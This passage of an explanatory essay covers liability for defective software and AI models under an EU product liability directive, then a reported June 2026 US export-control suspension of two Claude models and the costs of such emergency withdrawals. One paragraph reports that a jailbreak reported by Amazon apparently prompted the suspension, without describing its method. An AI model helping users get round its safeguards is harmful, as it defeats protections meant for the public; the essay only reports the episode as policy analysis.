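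A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. Under Article 11, it loses this defence if the defect comes from the lack of a software update that was needed for safety and within its control. Suppose a flaw in a medical device injures ten patients a year, each with a claim worth €100,000, and a repair costs €2 million. The repair pays for itself in two years if all ten claim successfully, but takes ten years if only two do, which may be longer than the device will last.

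Under Article 7, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the directive doesn't oblige anyone to offer the newest model. Epic's second sepsis model would not by itself make the first defective, but evidence that the first missed too many cases might.

Many people harmed by flawed models will get nothing from the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover the wages a qualified applicant loses when a hiring model rejects them. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable.

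Products sold before the cut-off again get easier treatment, because they stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. A substantial modification can make an old product legally new, so a manufacturer may face stricter liability after a major repair to an old, flawed device than if it had left the device alone.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models

A government can remove a hosted model quickly, as the United States showed in June 2026. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government used export controls to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for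 every customer.

The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic began to restore access on July 1. Customers had lost access to the models for 19 days, nearly a quarter of the 84 days between the models' release and their successors' release. They had received almost no notice, whereas Anthropic usually gives at least 60 days.

It is hard to tell whether the withdrawal was a mistake. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department ended the restrictions after reviewing national security concerns. Officials may have found that the danger was smaller than they had feared, or Anthropic may have reduced it.

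Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. By its account, Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak (a way to get round a model's safeguards), and the government acted without formal tests or an agreed threshold for danger. The order also reached well beyond its wording, stopping Americans from using the models too.

Officials can be right to suspend a model before the evidence is complete. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm a day, and that suspending it costs customers $2 million a day. Suspending it avoids $5 million of expected harm a day, so the suspension is worth the cost. If tests then reduce the chance to 2%, the expected harm falls to $1 million a day and the model should return. Finishing those tests in 5 days instead of 19 would save customers $28 million. An emergency order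 would therefore do less damage if it named the suspected flaw, specified the test that would end the suspension, and expired unless officials renewed it.

The US government has not published rules of this kind. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the government reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models in August but declined to make it public. In October, Lawfare, a website about law and national security, also described the arrangement as de facto licensing. Developers and customers therefore can't look up what would cause another withdrawal.

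A mistaken withdrawal can also keep older models in use longer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's newest models, so customers who lost them had to return to an earlier model, switch to a competitor or wait.

The episode also depended on Anthropic's control of the computers that ran the models. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, people abroad could have copied them before the order arrived. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the government's framework leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.
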